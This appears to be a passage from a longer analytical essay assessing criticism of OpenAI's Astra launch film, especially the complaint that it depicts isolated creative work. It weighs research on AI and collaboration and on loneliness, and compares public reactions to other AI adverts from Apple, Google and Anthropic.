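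Foley's word "superfluous" still goes further than the film does. Judging by the film, OpenAI more likely overlooked artists than wanted to dismiss them, though that may not reassure them. OpenAI could have avoided much of the problem by showing a 3D artist rejecting Astra's first rocket and changing the fins.

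## One person alone with a screen

Joe Foley's broadest objection in Creative Bloq was that the film seemed to suggest that creative work now means "one person alone in a room talking to a screen", and that Astra has removed the few remaining reasons to deal with anybody else. This objection would apply even if Astra never put an artist out of work. Foley asked whether the fashion designer has any friends to play tennis with, or whether ChatGPT will take her place on the court too. He imagined the printed rocket decorating a "lonely living room".

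Foley makes this case in a few sentences, partly as jokes, so the reader has to fill in the steps. They seem to be:

1. The film shows people working and running their lives by talking to Astra, with nobody else involved.
2. Astra does things for them that used to require another person.
3. If people work and live this way, they will have less contact with each other.
4. That would make their lives worse, and perhaps their work too.

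Published descriptions of the film are enough to judge the first two steps, but the other two are predictions about how people behave. Researchers have run experiments on AI and teamwork and on AI and loneliness, but none of these experiments tested anything like the film's scenes, and most used much older models than Astra.

### Being alone and being lonely

Foley moves quickly from "alone" to "lonely", but the two are different. Solitude means being alone for a while, and many people seek it out to concentrate. Isolation means having little contact with others. Loneliness is the distress of having less contact than one wants. An illustrator who draws alone all day and then has dinner with friends is not isolated, while someone in a crowded office can be lonely.

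Researchers measure feeling lonely separately from being alone. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the registered plan for a French trial, defines "subjective" loneliness as how lonely people feel and "objective" loneliness as how little they see of others in real life.

The film shows a man alone, talking to a screen, for a few seconds. That isn't enough to tell whom he sees in the evening or whether he wishes he saw more people. Foley's remarks about the designer's friends and the lonely living room are guesses about the rest of these people's lives.

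### Collaborators and errands

In the film, Astra also replaces very different kinds of contact. When it orders dinner or books a tennis court, it spares the user a brief exchange with a restaurant or a club. Most people could already do both through an app, so Astra mainly saves them some tapping. A person who lives alone might miss chatting with the staff, but apps had largely replaced those chats before Astra.

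A collaborator is harder to replace. Another artist can dislike the rocket, suggest something the man hadn't thought of, teach him a technique or become a friend. Foley wrote of "obligations" to interact with others. That word fits the errands, but few artists would call a good collaborator an obligation. His objection is much more serious if it concerns collaborators.

The rocket scene is a weak example of that loss, since the man probably wasn't working with an illustrator or modeller before. The worry applies better to a studio where a writer, an artist and a programmer now talk every day because each needs something from the others.

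### Replies to Foley

Many artists already work alone. Modelling a detailed scene in Blender can take weeks, and an artist who gets the same scene from Astra in an afternoon has spent less time alone with a screen. This is a good answer to the complaint about solitude.

It is a weaker answer to the complaint about isolation, because people who work alone may still depend on others. Blender beginners watch other people's tutorials, ask for help on forums and post unfinished work for feedback. Someone who gets a rocket by asking for it doesn't need to do any of this, and may never meet the people who would have helped.

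OpenAI may also have shown one user at a time for clarity, because two people discussing the rocket would have made it harder to see what Astra was responding to. The 1979 demonstration had a single user too. But the film has several scenes, and none of the published accounts describes two people making something together. OpenAI could have included one such scene without confusing viewers, and its earlier adverts had shown people together.

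The tennis court is the best evidence against Foley's reading. People rarely book a court to play alone, so the designer presumably has a partner, and Astra has helped her arrange to meet that person. The man's dinner may also be for company, since the accounts don't say how many portions he ordered. On this view, Astra handles chores and leaves people more time for each other. But the film doesn't show the match, and it's uncertain whether people would spend the time that way.

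### Working with AI instead of a partner

The best-known experiment on whether AI can stand in for a colleague took place at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reported results for 776 professionals. The journal version, published in July 2026, covers 791.

The participants worked in research and development or on the commercial side. Between May and July 2024, each spent a day in an online workshop, developing an idea for a new product, a package or a way of selling something. The idea had to address a real problem in their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, who worked together over video.

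Participants came up with five ideas, chose one and developed it. Experts scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing which group it came from. Participants also rated their emotions before and after the task. The table compares the results with those of people who worked alone without AI. Differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary.

| Group | People | Quality of the proposal | Change in positive emotions | Change in negative emotions |
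|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Pair, no AI | 230 | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | +0.37 | +0.46 | -0.23 |
| Pair, with AI | 252 | +0.39 | +0.64 | -0.24 |

One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it. AI raised the quality of solo work by about 9.6%, while a human partner raised it by about 6.3%. Giving a partner to someone who already had AI made almost no difference to the average. A manager who cared only about that average could reasonably conclude that one employee with a screen was enough, which is close to what Foley fears.

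The case for a partner is stronger among the best proposals. About 15% of pairs with AI produced a proposal that ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 8% of individuals with AI and only 5.8% of individuals without it. The gap between the two AI groups fell just short of statistical significance. Pairs without AI were the best at recognising their own strongest idea, picking it about half the time, compared with roughly 37% in the groups with AI. Pairs with AI did no better at this than individuals with AI, so a partner may help less when both people are looking at an AI's suggestions.

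People who worked alone with AI finished the day in better spirits than pairs without it, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Foley, because neither of the emotional scores measured loneliness. The positive score combined enthusiasm, energy and excitement, and the negative score combined anxiety, frustration and distress. A person can be excited by a new tool and still miss having colleagues. The participants had also signed up partly to learn about AI, so some of the excitement may have been about trying it.

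The comparison also somewhat favored the AI, because most partners hardly knew each other and had one day together on a video call. The experiment shows that AI can match a near-stranger on a short task, but it doesn't show whether AI can replace a colleague of ten years or how people feel after working alone with it for months.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) studied work closer to the film's and recorded what people said to their partners. The researchers gave 2,234 people 40 minutes to make adverts for a think tank's annual report. Each worked with either another person or an AI agent that could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate pictures. Participants weren't told which kind of partner they had until afterwards, but nearly everyone with an AI partner guessed correctly.

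People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages, but these were mostly about the task. A typical request was "Can you generate an image with a professional looking person at a desk?" In human pairs, the share of social and emotional messages was 23% higher, and one person apologised for a delay because they "had to grab coffee". As far as the published accounts show, the requests in OpenAI's film are all about the task.

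Human pairs who made more small talk also made more adverts, so the small talk may have helped them. Among people with an AI partner, more small talk went with lower-quality adverts. These are correlations, and chatty pairs may have differed in other ways. Still, they suggest that people have good reason to skip small talk with a machine, and that they lose some pleasant contact when it replaces a person.

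People with an AI partner made 50% more adverts each than people with a human partner, with better text. But their adverts were more alike, and human pairs produced better images, perhaps because two people could argue over a picture until both were happy with it. When Ju and Aral ran a sample of the adverts on X, the two groups' adverts performed about equally well. The experiment took place in October 2024 with GPT-4o and the image generator DALL-E 3, so newer models may have closed the gap in image quality. It also had no group of people working alone, so it cannot show whether a solitary artist would be better off with Astra than without it.

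### Asking the machine before a colleague

People can lose contact with colleagues even if they keep the same job and team. Much everyday contact starts with a question, and AI can answer many of these. Axios' *AI is making the workplace lonelier* (2025) reported that some engineers at Anthropic now ask Claude things they used to ask each other. One employee, who enjoyed working with other people, found it "sad that I 'need' them less now".

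In HR Reporter's *'AI is my best friend in my work'*, a researcher named Hadley described the same change in her own work. She often no longer contacts colleagues, experts or research assistants when she once would have. She worries that people who stop asking for help also lose the trust that asking builds, and that their social skills may decline as they get used to a partner that is easier to deal with.

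*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea with 248 US office workers. Each participant read ten short descriptions of a task, such as brainstorming or checking a draft, in which "you" had done the work with or without AI. They then rated how likely they were to seek a colleague's feedback and how willing they were to involve that colleague.

Using AI lowered people's intention to seek help by an average of 0.24 points on a five-point scale. The fall was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points) and was also clear for checking a draft (0.26). It was smaller when people wanted reassurance about their own view, and could have been due to chance. One participant expected better ideas from AI than from co-workers. The fall for brainstorming is bad news for creative teams, because that is when an unexpected suggestion from someone else is most valuable.

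It made no detectable difference whether the AI had helped with the task or done all of it. On this evidence, someone who directs Astra closely would be no more likely to ask a colleague about the rocket than someone who delegates the whole design.

People were more willing to seek help when they had used AI in a workspace their colleagues could see than when they had used it privately, partly because they wouldn't have to explain the problem from the beginning. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that private use lowered the intention to seek help by about 0.4 points and shared use by only about 0.1. The wall-sized screen in OpenAI's film would suit shared use very well, but the person using it is alone.

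The study measured what people said they would do in an imagined office with a deadline that day, and didn't count real conversations. It included only people who already used AI regularly and didn't distrust it, and most were analysts, software developers or project managers, not artists. It supports Foley's prediction that AI can reduce contact at work, but the effect was modest.

In *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) used interviews and design workshops to ask ten game writers and ten visual designers in South Korea how AI might help them work together. Designers had to interpret long story documents, and remote work or differences in rank could make it hard to ask the writer what a passage meant. Many hoped that AI would turn the text into reference pictures or answer questions about the fictional world.

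A tool like that could prevent misunderstandings and spare a junior designer some embarrassment, but the designer would also ask the writer fewer questions. One experienced designer warned that time-saving tools "shouldn't lead to a lack of communication", and wanted teams to keep their regular meetings and feedback sessions. Others hoped that saving time on repetitive drawings, such as a character's different poses and outfits, would let them talk to the writers more.

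One writer preferred to show the design team only finished results because of the prejudice against using AI. If many people feel this way, the shared workspaces that looked promising in the American study may be hard to introduce in creative teams. But Kim and colleagues recorded hopes and fears about future tools, so their study can't show whether AI has made game teams talk more or less.

Developers can also design an agent for a group. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes Team Agent, which had its own account in real teams' chats and shared documents. Its developers, some of whom helped write the study, gave it a friendly personality and wanted it to strengthen the connections between team members. According to the study's subtitle, the agent "collides" with the human side of work, so the experiment evidently didn't go entirely smoothly. Even so, it shows that the arrangement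 in OpenAI's film, with one person giving orders to one machine, is a choice rather than something Astra's abilities require.

### Chatbots and loneliness

Most research on AI and loneliness concerns people who talk to a chatbot about themselves. The man in the film asks for a rocket and dinner, so these studies are only indirect evidence about him. They are more relevant to Foley's wider view that talking to a machine takes up time people once spent with each other.

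In one of the larger trials, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness separately from contact with other people, and also measured emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

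The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported small differences between these groups, including slightly less loneliness among people who used voice. A revised version found that the assigned conditions had no significant effects. Speaking to the machine, as people do in the film, therefore had no clear benefit or harm compared with typing.

People who chose to use the chatbot for longer did worse in both versions. In the first, they were lonelier at the end of the month, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. But the researchers didn't assign how long people used it, so something else, such as a bad month, could have led people both to use ChatGPT more and to withdraw from others.

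On average, participants' loneliness fell very slightly during the four weeks, and so did their contact with other people. This is a small example of how less contact doesn't always bring more loneliness. The trial can't show that ChatGPT caused either change, because every participant used it, and holidays or the season might have had the same effect. Participants also used it for only a little over five minutes a day on average, far less than an artist might spend working with an agent.

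A larger French trial did have a comparison group. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The trial included 12,365 adults, according to Osmonbekov's (2026) Fortune article, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

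People in the AI group enjoyed the conversations, but by the end they were lonelier and less satisfied with life than the comparison group, and had more symptoms of low mood. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family in person. Fréget suggested to Fortune that talking to an AI might sometimes prolong brooding and leave a person slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. That explanation is a guess, but because people were assigned to the groups at random, the conversations probably caused the differences.

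This is the strongest evidence for Foley's third step, because it shows that people can enjoy talking to a machine and end up seeing less of each other. It may not apply to Astra's work in the film, because asking for a 3D model mostly replaces hours in Blender, while a personal conversation can replace a call to a friend. The French researchers didn't assign people to practical tasks, so their study doesn't show whether those have the same effect.

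Other studies have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot over a week, although loneliness also fell in the control group. Osmonbekov says a New York programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot also reported a decline. These results and the French ones may both be right, because people could feel less lonely straight after a conversation but lonelier over a month if the conversations gradually replace other company, and an older person with few visitors has less company to lose.

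The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reported an experiment with new college students in which texting a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks reduced loneliness by about 9%. Messaging a chatbot reduced it by about 2%, no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thought the chatbot did worse because people never get the chance to give it anything back. The man in the film likewise can do nothing for Astra, whereas an artist who helps a colleague with a difficult model may later get help in return, and both may enjoy being useful.

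Loneliness can also come before increased chatbot use. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which the study measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, the order was reversed, and people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. If this also happens with agents such as Astra, a survey that found lonely people among Astra's heaviest users would not show that Astra had made them lonely.

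## How the reaction compares with that to other AI adverts

OpenAI's launch film drew less documented criticism than some other AI adverts, although it may have had a much larger audience. The complaints about it resembled earlier ones. In 2024 Google took an advert off the air because viewers disliked seeing a chatbot write a child's letter, and Apple apologised for one in which a machine crushed musical instruments and paint.

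### The size of the reaction

Roam reported that OpenAI's film had about 133 million views within days, but did not explain how it counted them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's New AI Ad Is So Disturbing* gives 3.3 million views on X for "There's Hope in Hard Questions", which Anthropic released on 9 July 2026 and many viewers found creepy. If both figures are right, OpenAI's film had about 40 times as many views. However, Roam may have added up views from several platforms, and the Anthropic figure covers only X.

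Anthropic's film nevertheless got more bad press. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, and IBTimes UK both ran news stories about the backlash, and IBTimes UK mentions further pieces in Fast Company and Futurism. The critical coverage of OpenAI's film consists mainly of Creative Bloq's *OpenAI's controversial ChatGPT-6 Astra advert paints a sad vision of the future* (2026) and GeenStijl's blog post. VICE was also scornful about the launch, but it criticised the model's games rather than the film. The trade magazine Muse by Clios called the film "derided", but only in passing.

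The difference is probably due in part to Sam Altman, who mocked Anthropic's film on X and so gave reporters a story about two rival companies. Nobody as prominent is known to have attacked OpenAI's film.

Neither Creative Bloq nor Muse cites a survey, an audience test or a count of complaints, so the share of viewers who disliked the film is unknown. Even a very small share could be a lot of people. If one view in a thousand annoyed someone, that would be 133,000 views.

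### Four possible explanations

Critics have given many reasons for disliking AI adverts, and most of them fit one of these explanations:

- The advert shows a machine doing something that people value doing themselves.
- It makes the people who use AI look incapable or lazy.
- It uses artists' work, or destroys their work or tools.
- Its tone is frightening.

An advert can have more than one of these faults. A good explanation should fit the adverts people disliked better than it fits the ones they liked.

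### Things people want to do themselves

The clearest example is Google's 2024 advert for its chatbot Gemini, in which a father asks Gemini to write a letter from his young daughter to an Olympic athlete she admires. Google pulled the advert because the reaction was so poor, according to an essay in the American magazine Mother Jones. Its writer thought the father was giving up time with his daughter and denying her the chance to express herself. A fan letter is also worth little to the athlete unless the fan wrote it, however good Gemini's prose is.

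The rocket in OpenAI's film is a milder case than the letter in Google's advert. No child loses anything, and nobody receives the rocket thinking the man drew it. But plenty of people enjoy drawing and modelling, and Blender users, who have spent months learning to do it, are among those most likely to see the scene as Google's viewers saw the letter. The techAU writer, who regarded execution as friction, saw a machine removing a nuisance.

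OpenAI's 2025 campaign for ChatGPT mostly showed people doing the enjoyable part themselves. In one advert, "Dish", a man uses a recipe from ChatGPT to cook pasta for a woman, who then tastes it. Fear's *Tired of soulless tech branding?*, in Creative Bloq, praised the campaign for presenting AI as a practical assistant in everyday life.

"The Notice", a short film OpenAI released in India in October 2026, goes further in this direction. A large property developer claims a family's ancestral house and farmland, and the family can't find the deeds, so it asks ChatGPT for help. Few people would miss doing that kind of work. Derungs (2026), in *An ad from an AI company that's entirely human*, called the film gripping and warm, and said many commentators had praised its use of real actors and locations. His blog collects adverts he admires, so it doesn't show how Indian viewers in general felt.

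One marketing columnist was cooler about an earlier Indian campaign. In adverts from December 2025, ChatGPT offered a strategy for getting into a competitive cricket team, a business model for a grocer and a plan for starting a cricket school. Financial Express' *ChatGPT's India debut* argued that this reduced hard-won human expertise to a routine AI skill. The columnist would have preferred ChatGPT to help people find the right coach or adviser. This objection is more about the coach than the player, because the player still has to play. It is therefore closer to the worry about replacing artists than to the complaint about the letter.

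### Users who look incapable

*We Are Living in a Golden Era of Stupid Tech Advertisements* (2026), by Samantha Cole, a journalist at the technology news site 404 Media, makes the fullest case that AI adverts insult their audience. Her main example is OpenAI's November 2026 film for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. She describes office workers using the models to produce pointless reports they have been putting off, then handing them to out-of-touch bosses. In her account, nobody checks the results and everyone looks slightly smug.

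Cole compares this with Apple's "1984" advert, in which a runner throws a sledgehammer at a giant screen and frees a crowd from Big Brother. Apple was telling customers that they could be rebels. Cole thinks technology companies now misread what ordinary people want and find inspiring, and that their adverts reveal a low opinion of the public. She describes an October advert for Microsoft Copilot in which a man who envies a colleague's presentation whispers to the screen to make his own beautiful, then receives an absurd amount of praise. In Apple's November advert for a home device called HomeView, a father forgets an evening out with his wife.

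Cole also compares these adverts with older ones. Infomercials in the 1990s showed people dropping plastic containers all over the kitchen until they got Tupperware. The "kitchens of the future" films of the 1950s at least treated homemakers as experts in their own work, and the makers of the Snuggie, a blanket with sleeves, never implied that viewers were too stupid for their jobs. In *Who asked for this?*, a newsletter from the same day, she wrote that recent adverts from Ring, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic depicted audiences as "lazy, incapable, or doomed".

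Cole's argument is strongest on the office adverts, because showing someone hand in a report without reading it reflects badly on the software. OpenAI may have meant the November film as a joke about pointless office work, aimed at the bosses. The employees would then be acting sensibly, though Cole could fairly reply that the joke still depends on nobody caring about the result.

Other examples don't fit the argument as well. Ring's Super Bowl advert showed a neighbourhood's doorbell cameras finding a lost golden retriever, and Cole herself says people were angry about surveillance. She also mentions "Lemmings", Apple's 1985 advert in which office workers walk off a cliff in single file, which suggests technology companies were already belittling office workers a year after "1984". Part of her evidence that people hate these adverts is individual posts on X and LinkedIn, which could come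 from a small minority.

The man in the September launch film has one idea after another and Astra carries them out, so he doesn't look incapable. The woman who asks Astra to find a picture in her own downloads folder fits Cole's description better, but none of the film's critics mentioned her.

On 5 September, two days after the launch film came out, OpenAI released an Indian film for Teachers' Day that pokes fun at this kind of delegation. Inc. Russia describes pupils who hand in unusually polished homework or recite complicated explanations, then struggle when the teacher asks a simple follow-up question. The pupils look lazy, and the teacher, who knows how each of them normally writes, can tell the work isn't theirs. Inc. Russia takes the message to be that pupils can use ChatGPT to understand a subject but shouldn't let it do the whole job.

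The two films don't strictly contradict each other, because homework is meant to teach something, whereas the man may only want a rocket. They could look contradictory to someone who is modelling a rocket to learn Blender.

### Artists' work and tools

In May 2024 Apple advertised a new, very thin iPad with "Crush", in which a hydraulic press flattens musical instruments, cans of paint and other creative tools, and the tablet appears in their place. Many artists were appalled. Apple apologised within days, said it had "missed the mark" and dropped its plan to show the advert on television.

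"Crush" advertised a tablet, but it came out when many artists already feared that AI would replace them, and its hydraulic press was an unfortunate symbol of that fear. It involved no copyright dispute. Apple had presumably bought the instruments, just as OpenAI was free to use Blender, so both cases show that lawful use of creative tools can offend people who love them. OpenAI's film is gentler, because it shows Blender being put to good use rather than destroyed. Joanna Kobierska objected that a particular picture she had made appeared in OpenAI's film, and "Crush" prompted no equivalent complaint.

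A closer comparison is the music in OpenAI's 2025 campaign. The Mother Jones writer had listened to "Fool", a song by Perfume Genius about gay men and straight culture, hundreds of times, and was upset to hear something so personal used to sell a chatbot in the advert "Dish". OpenAI presumably had permission, since companies normally license the songs in their adverts. Permission would have mattered more to Kobierska, who could have refused it, but it wouldn't necessarily have placated people who admire her work.

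But the same campaign pleased Fear, partly because OpenAI had hired a director and a photographer and shot it on 35mm film without using AI. So an AI company can win some goodwill by commissioning artists' work.

### A frightening tone

Hall (2026) reports in *Mother's new Anthropic ad* that the advertising agency Mother made "There's Hope in Hard Questions" for Anthropic shortly after winning a major prize for its previous work for the company. According to NDTV, the film opens with a burning house, then shows cameras identifying people's faces, somebody sleeping rough, a cemetery and miners at work. Voices ask whether AI can be trusted and who would stop it if necessary. The film then becomes more hopeful and encourages people to ask hard questions, and Anthropic promises to be more open.

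Many viewers remembered only the beginning. NDTV collected comments comparing the film to a dystopian trailer or a public warning against AI, and some marketing professionals thought the images had overshadowed the message. Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire. Defenders said Anthropic was building trust by admitting the risks, and one viewer found the film beautiful and truthful. IBTimes UK compares this strategy with the confessional adverts that banks ran after the 2008 financial crisis, but doesn't say whether those adverts worked.

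A frightening tone explains the reaction in this case well, because the film doesn't show anyone handing over enjoyable work and nobody complained that it used an existing artwork. It doesn't explain the reaction to the Astra film, which is cheerful throughout. Joe Foley called that film bleak in Creative Bloq, but he was describing the way of life he saw in it, and the film's makers evidently didn't intend to alarm anybody.

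A disturbing scene can also succeed as comedy. Anthropic's adverts for the Super Bowl in February 2026 made fun of OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. The Los Angeles Times' *Super Bowl spots spark fight over whether we're ready for ads* (2026) describes one in which a man asks a therapist, who stands for a rival chatbot, how to communicate better with his mother. She gives him some sensible advice and then recommends a dating site for meeting older women. A trusted adviser secretly working for an advertiser is quite a sinister idea, but PC Gamer's *Did they hit a nerve?* found the adverts very funny, and two of them won the Film Grand Prix at the Cannes Lions advertising festival, according to MediaPost's *Day 5 Cannes Lions Awards* (2026). These adverts mocked a competitor, whereas the July film was meant to make viewers afraid of Anthropic's own kind of product.

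### How well the explanations fit

The table applies the four explanations to the main cases. The entries are judgements based on published descriptions, and another viewer might reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Advert | Machine does something people value | Users look incapable | Artists' work or tools | Frightening tone | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, "Crush" (2024) | No | No | Yes, it destroys tools | Partly | Apple apologised |
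| Google, letter to an athlete (2024) | Yes | Partly | No | No | Google withdrew it |
| OpenAI, 35mm campaign (2025) | Partly | Partly | Yes, songs | No | Fear praised it; Mother Jones criticised it |
| Anthropic, "There's Hope in Hard Questions" (July 2026) | No | No | No | Yes | Widespread mockery, some defenders |
| OpenAI, Astra launch film (September 2026) | Yes | Mostly no | Yes, a picture and Blender | No | Much praise, some criticism |
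| OpenAI, "The Notice" (October 2026) | No | No | No | No | Derungs praised it |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 film (November 2026) | Mostly no | Yes | No | No | Cole criticised it |

No single explanation covers every advert that people disliked, but two apply to the Astra film, and they match its two groups of objectors fairly well. Kobierska and the Blender user were upset about the use of a picture and a program, while GeenStijl's writer was upset about a machine doing the creating.

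"The Notice" has none of the four faults, and Derungs liked it, as the explanations predict. But one favourable review is weak evidence. The choice of adverts may also make the explanations look better than they are, because "Crush" and Google's letter are famous only for having gone wrong. A proper test would include adverts that showed a machine doing something people enjoy doing and drew no complaints, but such adverts rarely make the news.

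Foley's next complaint about OpenAI's advertising doesn't fit any of the four. On 30 November, Foley (2026) asked in *ChatGPT's optical illusion ads give the wrong message about AI* why the company was promoting "the worst aspect of generative AI". He probably meant its capacity to deceive, since an optical illusion works by fooling the eye. Even a clever, harmless campaign like that could remind people of a reason to distrust the product.

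### Hiding the machine or showing it

The Mother Jones essay also criticises adverts that keep the technology out of sight. In "Dish", the woman tastes the pasta and says it's really good before the man's request to ChatGPT appears as text over the picture. Nobody in the campaign picks up a phone or stops to type. The writer argues that this makes the chatbot seem a natural, effortless part of doing anything.

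According to the essay, an Anthropic campaign takes the same approach, representing Claude as white lines that trace climbers' routes and dancers' limbs. Alex Hanna, co-author of *The AI Con*, told Mother Jones that such adverts might revive "ubiquitous computing", an idea from the late 1980s that technology should blend into its surroundings until people no longer notice it. The essay also draws a parallel with IBM, which asked the designers Charles and Ray Eames for a film about computers in 1958, when the public associated the machines with nuclear weapons. The Eameses produced one with friendly, round-faced cartoon characters.

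The essay's writer thinks AI companies show their real aims when they advertise to one another. In October 2024 Artisan, a business software company, put up billboards in the San Francisco area with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". The writer sees a similar view of people behind the gentler ChatGPT adverts, and concludes that if everybody lived as those adverts suggest, no one would ever again open a cookbook, hire a personal trainer or learn a trick from a mechanic.

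The part about motive is convincing, because a company whose product worries people has an obvious reason to make it look familiar. The industry is fairly open about this. In AdExchanger's *AI Made A Record Play During Super Bowl LX*, Andrew Frank, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that AI companies want to replace their "fake and sloppy" image with one of emotional connection, an approach he calls "AI humanism". MediaPost's *OpenAI Embraces Retro Ads To Humanize AI Ahead Of IPO* (2026) linked OpenAI's retro-style adverts of June 2026 to its need for brand awareness before a possible stock market flotation.

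The conclusion about cookbooks and mechanics is much weaker, because a man who gets one recipe from ChatGPT can still own cookbooks and call his mother for cooking advice. Artisan's slogan is evidence about Artisan, not OpenAI, because Artisan sells a different product to different customers.

Fear and the Mother Jones writer both noticed the warm pictures and ordinary homes in the 35mm films, and both saw an attempt to make AI seem human. Fear found this refreshing after years of sterile technology adverts, while the Mother Jones writer thought it disguised the product.

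The Astra film, by contrast, shows people giving orders to a screen in scene after scene. It leaves out the waiting, but is otherwise a more candid picture of using an AI system than "Dish", and Foley found it bleak. So an AI company can expect complaints whether it conceals the machine or puts it at the centre.

"The Notice" may suggest a way around this. ChatGPT openly handles several everyday tasks in under five minutes, but it does so among a large family that treats it as a member. The Astra film might have had some of the same warmth if it had shown two friends arguing over the rocket. That change would not have satisfied Kobierska, because her picture would still have been in the film.

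### What measurements of viewers' reactions found

The best figures on how people responded to AI adverts come from the Super Bowl in February 2026. Marketing Brew's *About that AI Bowl* (2026) reports that 15 of the 66 commercials were either paid for by AI companies or made with AI's help. Several companies analysed what people posted online, and their results appeared in Marketing Brew and in Digiday's *In the age of AI content, The Super Bowl felt old-fashioned*.

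| Company | What it analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meltwater | Mentions of the AI adverts as a group | Nearly 50% negative |
| PeakMetrics | Mentions of ChatGPT and Claude | About 15% positive and 3.5% negative for each |
| Sprout Social | Reactions to individual adverts | 44% positive for OpenAI, 41% for Anthropic, 88% for Oakley and Meta |
| Dig | Posts about how adverts were produced | 92.4% favoured traditional production with real actors |

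Meltwater called the overall reception of the AI adverts "sharply negative" and found it much worse than that of Super Bowl adverts in general. Some people saw the AI adverts as a sign that the industry was putting less effort into creative work. Dig's result is consistent with this, and suggests that OpenAI made a good choice in shooting the 35mm campaign and "The Notice" with film crews.

The PeakMetrics figures look much better for the two biggest brands, ChatGPT and Claude, with about four positive mentions for every negative one. More than 80% of the mentions were neither, so most people who named either brand apparently expressed no clear feeling. The results may differ from Meltwater's only because the two companies counted different things. Meltwater included adverts for other products, and people can complain about seeing yet another AI advert without naming a brand.

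The 88% for Oakley and Meta's joint smart glasses advert is harder to interpret. Digiday thought viewers warmed to the advert because it emphasised personality over technology. But it also starred the popular streamer iShowSpeed, whose fans would probably have responded well whatever he was advertising.

All four companies studied people who chose to post something. A panel test, in which a representative group watches an advert and rates it, would include people who never post. The Super Bowl figures also predate the Astra film by seven months and concern commercials shown during a football game. Figures for the 2025 campaign would be useful because it was the main attempt to avoid this kind of hostility, but Fear's review contains none. She admitted that it was unclear how committed AI sceptics would take the campaign.

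Surveys about AI in general suggest that Foley's worries are common. Mother Jones cites a Pew Research Center finding that 53% of Americans thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and 50% thought it would harm people's ability to form meaningful relationships. Those respondents were not judging an advert, though, and someone can hold both views and still enjoy a film about a rocket.

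### Why online complaints are a poor measure

An advertiser could reasonably ignore most of the complaints about the Astra film, because they came from a handful of people. Even at the Super Bowl, where the reaction to AI adverts was much larger, Meltwater found that these adverts accounted for only 6% of all mentions of adverts and 4% of the engagement.

People also complain about things an advertiser never did. In February 2026 an X user posted a picture of a supposed ChatGPT billboard that showed a heartbroken woman among takeaway boxes. The Portuguese technology site Pplware explains in *O outdoor falso do ChatGPT que confundiu a Internet* that somebody had made it with AI as a parody, and that it still carried the watermark of the image generator Nano Banana. Many people thought it was real and criticised it. Creative Bloq's *ChatGPT's new billboard ads are giving me tonal whiplash*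 included the sobbing woman in its case against the campaign, and argued that fixing a tractor is not the same as fixing a broken heart. Fear, a trade journalist who had praised OpenAI's real adverts, wrote that article too and mistook the fake for one of them.

Competitors also add to the discussion. Altman responded to Anthropic's Super Bowl adverts with a long post calling them funny but dishonest, and according to Digiday, much of the online discussion then treated the two companies' adverts as episodes in a feud. Anthropic's Instagram post got about 33,000 engagements, compared with roughly 1,600 for OpenAI's, but Anthropic's share of positive reactions was slightly lower. A PC Gamer writer who was delighted with the adverts admitted that Anthropic had in a sense won by getting him to write about them.

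A disliked advert can still succeed. The infomercials that Cole mentions were easy to ridicule, but companies presumably kept paying for them because they sold containers and blankets. OpenAI may have wanted the launch film to impress developers, business customers and investors more than artists. Sales or subscriptions in the following weeks would be a better measure of whether it impressed them, although it would be hard to separate the film's effect from the effects of the model's merits and its messy rollout.

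Complaints can still change what a company does. Google withdrew its letter advert and Apple apologised for "Crush", presumably because the anger threatened to do them more harm than the adverts did good. OpenAI isn't known to have withdrawn or altered the Astra film. In October it released "The Notice", which features actors and a crowded family home, and in November it released the film about office workers who hand over their reports unread. OpenAI may have planned both before September, and they are conflicting evidence about its approach, so they offer little sign that the Blender users' complaints changed it.
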